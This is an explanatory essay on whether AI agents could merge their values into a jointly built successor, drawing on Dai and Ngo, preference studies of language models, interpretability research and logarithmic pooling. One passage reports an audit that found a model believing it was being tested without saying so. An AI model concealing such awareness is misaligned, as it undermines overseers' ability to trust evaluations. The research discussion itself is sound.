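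A learned evaluator is also reliable only for outcomes that resemble the ones it learned from. Suppose A's evaluator gives 0.9 to a warehouse full of paperclips but mistakenly gives 1 to a warehouse full of pictures of paperclips. The error may not have mattered before if A never thought of making pictures. A more capable successor that searches more widely could find the error and make pictures instead of paperclips, and A would lose its share of the bargain even though no one cheated.

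The evaluator may be so entangled with the rest of the network that A can't isolate it. Dai answered that AIs with cleanly separable values would outcompete the others if they were nearly as intelligent, because they could merge. He also expected AIs that repeatedly improve themselves to end up with a utility function, or some other stable and explicit record of their values, which would protect them against manipulation and gradual drift and make it easier to cooperate. Dai is predicting which AIs will eventually win, and his prediction depends on the assumption that having separable values doesn't make an AI much less capable. Ngo's first reaction was that AIs with explicit utility functions would compete about as well as symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand, has competed against neural networks.

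Dai's other reply doesn't rely on utility functions. Two AIs can negotiate over what a successor should value, in whatever terms they both understand, and build it together. Dai expected this to be much easier and take far fewer resources for AIs than anything comparable does for humans. Ngo objected that secure joint construction doesn't help much here, because if the successor is a neural network that nobody can interpret, both sides can watch every step of its construction and still not know what it values.

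### Legible goals and their human analogies

Ngo concluded that the main limit on merging is whether others can read an agent's goals, not whether the agent maximises expected utility. A neural network might maximise expected utility internally and still make a poor partner because nobody can tell what it values. As an example of an agent with readable goals that doesn't maximise expected utility, Ngo gave a cautious investor who wants only money. A reader pointed out that such an investor may be an ordinary expected utility maximiser. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, it values an even chance of $50 or $150 as much as a guaranteed sum of about $87, although the gamble averages $100. Garrabrant's product rule is a better example because it can be written in one line but breaks the independence axiom.

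Companies come fairly close to having a legible goal, maximising shareholder value. Ngo thought this helps them raise money and merge. But the shareholders of two merging companies already want the same thing. If one company is worth $60 million and the other $40 million, they can divide the new shares 60–40, and everyone will want the new company to make as much money as possible. They bargain over how to split the proceeds and not over what the company should value, which is the hard part for A and B.

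A company's goal is also legible because it leaves much out. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes a count of daily active users at a social media platform, and then quarterly revenue in the market. Two platforms could merge on terms that accounted for all their revenue but ignored what their users wanted.

Ngo suggested that countries could unite through royal marriage, as in Spain, because the royal families' fairly simple interests stood in for everyone else's messy ones. The royals agreed because they were sure of power over the merged kingdom. A merger designed to serve each country as a whole would have been much harder to arrange. Royal marriage fails as a model for merging values because most of the people affected had no part in the bargain. In Ngo's modern version, a small council decides how very advanced AI will develop. A dictator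 could easily bring a country into the council in exchange for a seat, but a democracy might be deeply divided over giving its current leader so much power.

A reader of Dai's 2019 post thought that parents already build a joint successor, since they pass on a mixture of their values to their children, though with more randomness and drift. Dai answered that people generally hand their resources to their children as late as possible, while merging AIs would hand theirs to a successor as soon as possible. This suggests that people don't have children mainly to coordinate with each other. Parents also can't specify what a child will value or inspect the result, and a merger isn't reliable without both abilities.

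States have cooperated on a large scale without any of this. Another participant in that discussion noted that European powers constantly fought each other yet divided up much of Africa and Asia more or less peacefully. They did it by treaty, and each kept its own goals and army. Agents with illegible goals can clearly bargain over territory, but whether they can bargain over what a future agent will want is a harder question.

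### What language models choose

Language models, the neural networks behind today's AI systems, can be used to test whether something like a utility function can form without anyone writing one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented these outcomes in pairs to 23 models and made them choose one from each pair. They asked about each pair 20 times, reversing the order half the time because a model may be biased towards whichever option comes first.

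They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average, so the language model may choose either of two outcomes whose averages are close. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the first about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to some of the choices and used them to predict the others.

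For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The largest models chose in circles, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, less than 1% of the time. More capable models had more coherent preferences and valued gambles closer to the average value of their results. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

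Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, adding more of whatever made the outcome attractive each time. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that chooses an outcome over a rival should choose an improved version over that rival at least as often. If it prefers the rival to the improved version, its preferences go in a circle and no utility function can represent them.

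On average, 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed. The best result was 80.1%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned before answering. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so an inability to tell which version was better doesn't explain the failures. Larger models weren't consistently more coherent. Without reasoning, the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest, passed 25%, 54% and 41% of the time. With reasoning, they passed 58%, 74% and 59%.

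The test is strict, since a single small dip makes a sequence fail, and the choices usually followed a fairly smooth trend. The models therefore seem to have real preferences with many local inconsistencies. That may be enough to predict an ordinary choice, but a bargain depends on exact trade-offs. A and B's successor changed its plans completely when A's weight crossed 2/3, so an error of a few per cent in measuring what a party values can decide whether that party gets anything. The inconsistencies were also worst for personal freedom and religion, where parties are especially likely to need a compromise.

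The critique in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) seems to me more damaging to mergers, because it applies even if the preferences are perfectly coherent.

 

Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to some of the choices made by seven models and used them to predict 94.4% of the rest. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had sometimes ranked high and sometimes low.

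Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. Outcomes most people would consider harmful did make the work worse, so the models didn't ignore consequences altogether. But their own rankings had no detectable effect on how well they wrote. A successor that maximised the utilities fitted to such a model's answers might pursue something the model had never worked towards.

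Both studies relied on models' stated preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead examines which real tasks models choose, and cites another 2026 study of such choices that found only moderate coherence.

### Reading goals from the inside

If answers are an unreliable guide, B might examine A's network directly. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to predict a model's utility for an outcome from its network's internal activity. For a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the predictions were close to chance, but for one with 70 billion they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted to its choices. Larger networks therefore seem to contain something like a score for each outcome. But a probe can find a score that has little influence on what the network does, and Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest this is a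 real possibility.

Researchers have become less hopeful of a complete account of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now prioritizes work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Lindsey notes that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so outsiders learn less from reading it.

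One of the more promising tools translates a network's activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions exposed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

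Cammarata is more optimistic, and offers the working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most neurons have an understandable role, even in models with trillions of parameters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), considers this important progress but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon. Even if Cammarata is right, B could know that one of A's neurons responds to paperclips and another to staples, and still not know how many staples A would give up for a paperclip. At the end of 2026, researchers can sometimes detect that a network is hiding a particular belief, but they can't extract a utility function that a rival could safely bargain over.

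### Combining networks without reading them

Engineers can combine two networks without finding out what either one values. They take two copies of a trained model, train one with a reward for brief answers and the other with a reward for thorough ones, and then average each parameter across the copies. By changing the proportions in the average, they can often get a range of behaviour between the two without further training.

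This is probably the nearest technical analogue to a merger, but the models don't bargain. The engineer chooses the proportions, and neither copy has a disagreement point or can refuse. The method also relies on the copies sharing an origin. If A and B come from different makers, weights at the same position in their networks may do unrelated jobs, and the average may do neither. Even for copies of one model, the average is not guaranteed to maximise the weighted sum of their rewards.

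The parties could instead mix the networks' outputs. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If two models use the same vocabulary, a program can average their logits before choosing each word. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) develops a theory that covers this kind of mixing.

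They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability, which is also the quantity that language models learn to maximise when they train on text. To combine two agents that give an outcome the probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the theory multiplies

*p*₁<sup>*w*</sup> × *p*₂<sup>1 − *w*</sup>,

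where *w* is the first agent's weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is called logarithmic pooling, because taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the two utilities. Harsanyi's formula therefore reappears, with the agents' own probabilities supplying the utility functions.

Pooling can also combine goals that nobody has written down. Suppose two copies of a model learn to earn different rewards, *r*₁ and *r*₂, with a penalty for straying from the original. If the training works perfectly, each copy's probability for an output is proportional to the original probability multiplied by *e*<sup>*r*/*k*</sup>, where *k* is the strength of the penalty. The pool then multiplies the original probability by *e* to the power of

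(*wr*₁ + (1 − *w*)*r*₂) / *k*,

which is what training a single copy on the weighted sum of the rewards would have produced. This is exact for complete outputs, but only approximate when a program mixes the models one word at a time.

In the theory, an agent gains from joining if its expected utility under the pool is higher than under its own distribution. Suppose A alone would make both products 90% of the time, only paperclips 9% of the time and only staples 1% of the time, and B is the mirror image. With equal weights, the results for A are as follows:

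| | Only paperclips | Only staples | Both | A's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 9% | 1% | 90% | −0.36 |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% | −0.32 |
| Average of the probabilities | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.45 |

B's results are the same with the products reversed, so both agents gain from the pool. Multiplication sharply reduces the probability of any outcome either agent dislikes, which leaves more probability for the outcome they both favour.

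Averaging the probabilities amounts to drawing lots and letting the winner act alone. Lee and colleagues proved that this can never make one agent better off without making another worse off. With two agents, each can gain only if the other's distribution is more concentrated than its own, so they can't both gain.

They also proved that logarithmic pooling can't benefit both agents when there are only two possible outcomes. If A gives paperclips an 80% chance and B gives them 60%, an equal pool gives them 71%. B gains because its favourite outcome becomes more likely, but A loses for the opposite reason. With three or more outcomes, every member can gain, as the table illustrates, but some agents remain incompatible whatever their weights. Suppose A gives paperclips 90% and two other outcomes 5% each, while B gives staples 90%. Each gains only if the pool gives its favourite outcome more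 than 90%, which is impossible for both at once.

These conditions are harder to meet than those of an ordinary merger, because the theory compares the pool with what each agent would do if it had the world to itself, whereas A and B's actual alternative to merging is war or trade. Some of the gain in the table also comes from an oddity in the model. Making both products with certainty is the best result by A's own utility function, and an expected utility maximiser would have chosen that without B's help.

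The theory does clarify what happens when a party is itself divided, as a state or a person may be. If several subagents pool to form A, replacing A with them in a larger pool changes nothing, provided their weights add up to A's. But A can gain from the larger pool while some of its subagents lose. A country might therefore benefit from a merger, judged by its overall goals, even though one of its factions is harmed. We can't use the theory to identify those factions, because any agent can split into any number of different subagents that pool back to the original. So Lee and colleagues don't claim that the subagents correspond to parts someone could find inside a real network.

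### The pressure to simplify

If agents with simple, explicit goals can merge most easily, others may feel pressure to become like them. Dai worried that people, or AIs that serve people, would turn themselves into expected utility maximisers before they understood what their utility functions should be, in order to join a winning coalition or defend themselves against one. An AI that wants only paperclips can state its goal exactly and keep it stable through repeated self-improvement, which gives it an advantage that Dai considered bad news.

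Suppose an AI that serves people can expect 60 units of what they value if it stays outside a coalition and 100 if it joins with a complete account of their values. It can write an account today that would secure 70, or spend ten years on one that would secure 95. If the coalition may close at any time, the AI has good reason to join now. Joining now secures 10 units more than staying out, but the successor will keep the incomplete goal, so people permanently lose the 25 units that ten more years of work would have added.

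Ngo's work on coalitional agents is partly an attempt to get the benefits of simple, legible goals without this cost. Ngo gave three reasons for optimism. The universe is very large, so there is a lot of room for bargains that benefit everyone. At any given time, few agents want their goals to become much simpler, so they share an interest in limiting this kind of competition. And agents that foresee a destructive conflict with simpler successors should look for an arrangement that avoids it. Ngo suggested a "generational contract", under which powerful agents spend some resources on the values of their weaker ancestors, so that each generation has less reason to fight the next.

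One reader replied that the size of the universe matters little to agents that value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. A and B are such agents, so they would compete for a second galaxy as hard as for the first. The shared interest in avoiding simplification helps only if agents with complicated goals can coordinate to protect it, and those are the agents that find coordination difficult. The generational contract works only if each generation believes that the next will honour it, or has some other reason to spend resources on the values of predecessors that can no longer punish it.

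The same reader thought that people might not need to simplify their values. An AI acting for them could bargain for a successor that keeps humans alive and later returns their share of the resources. That goal is short enough to state in a negotiation, and it refers to what people want without describing it. The parties would still have to agree on who counts as human and what returning the resources involves, but people could take as long as they liked to work out the rest.
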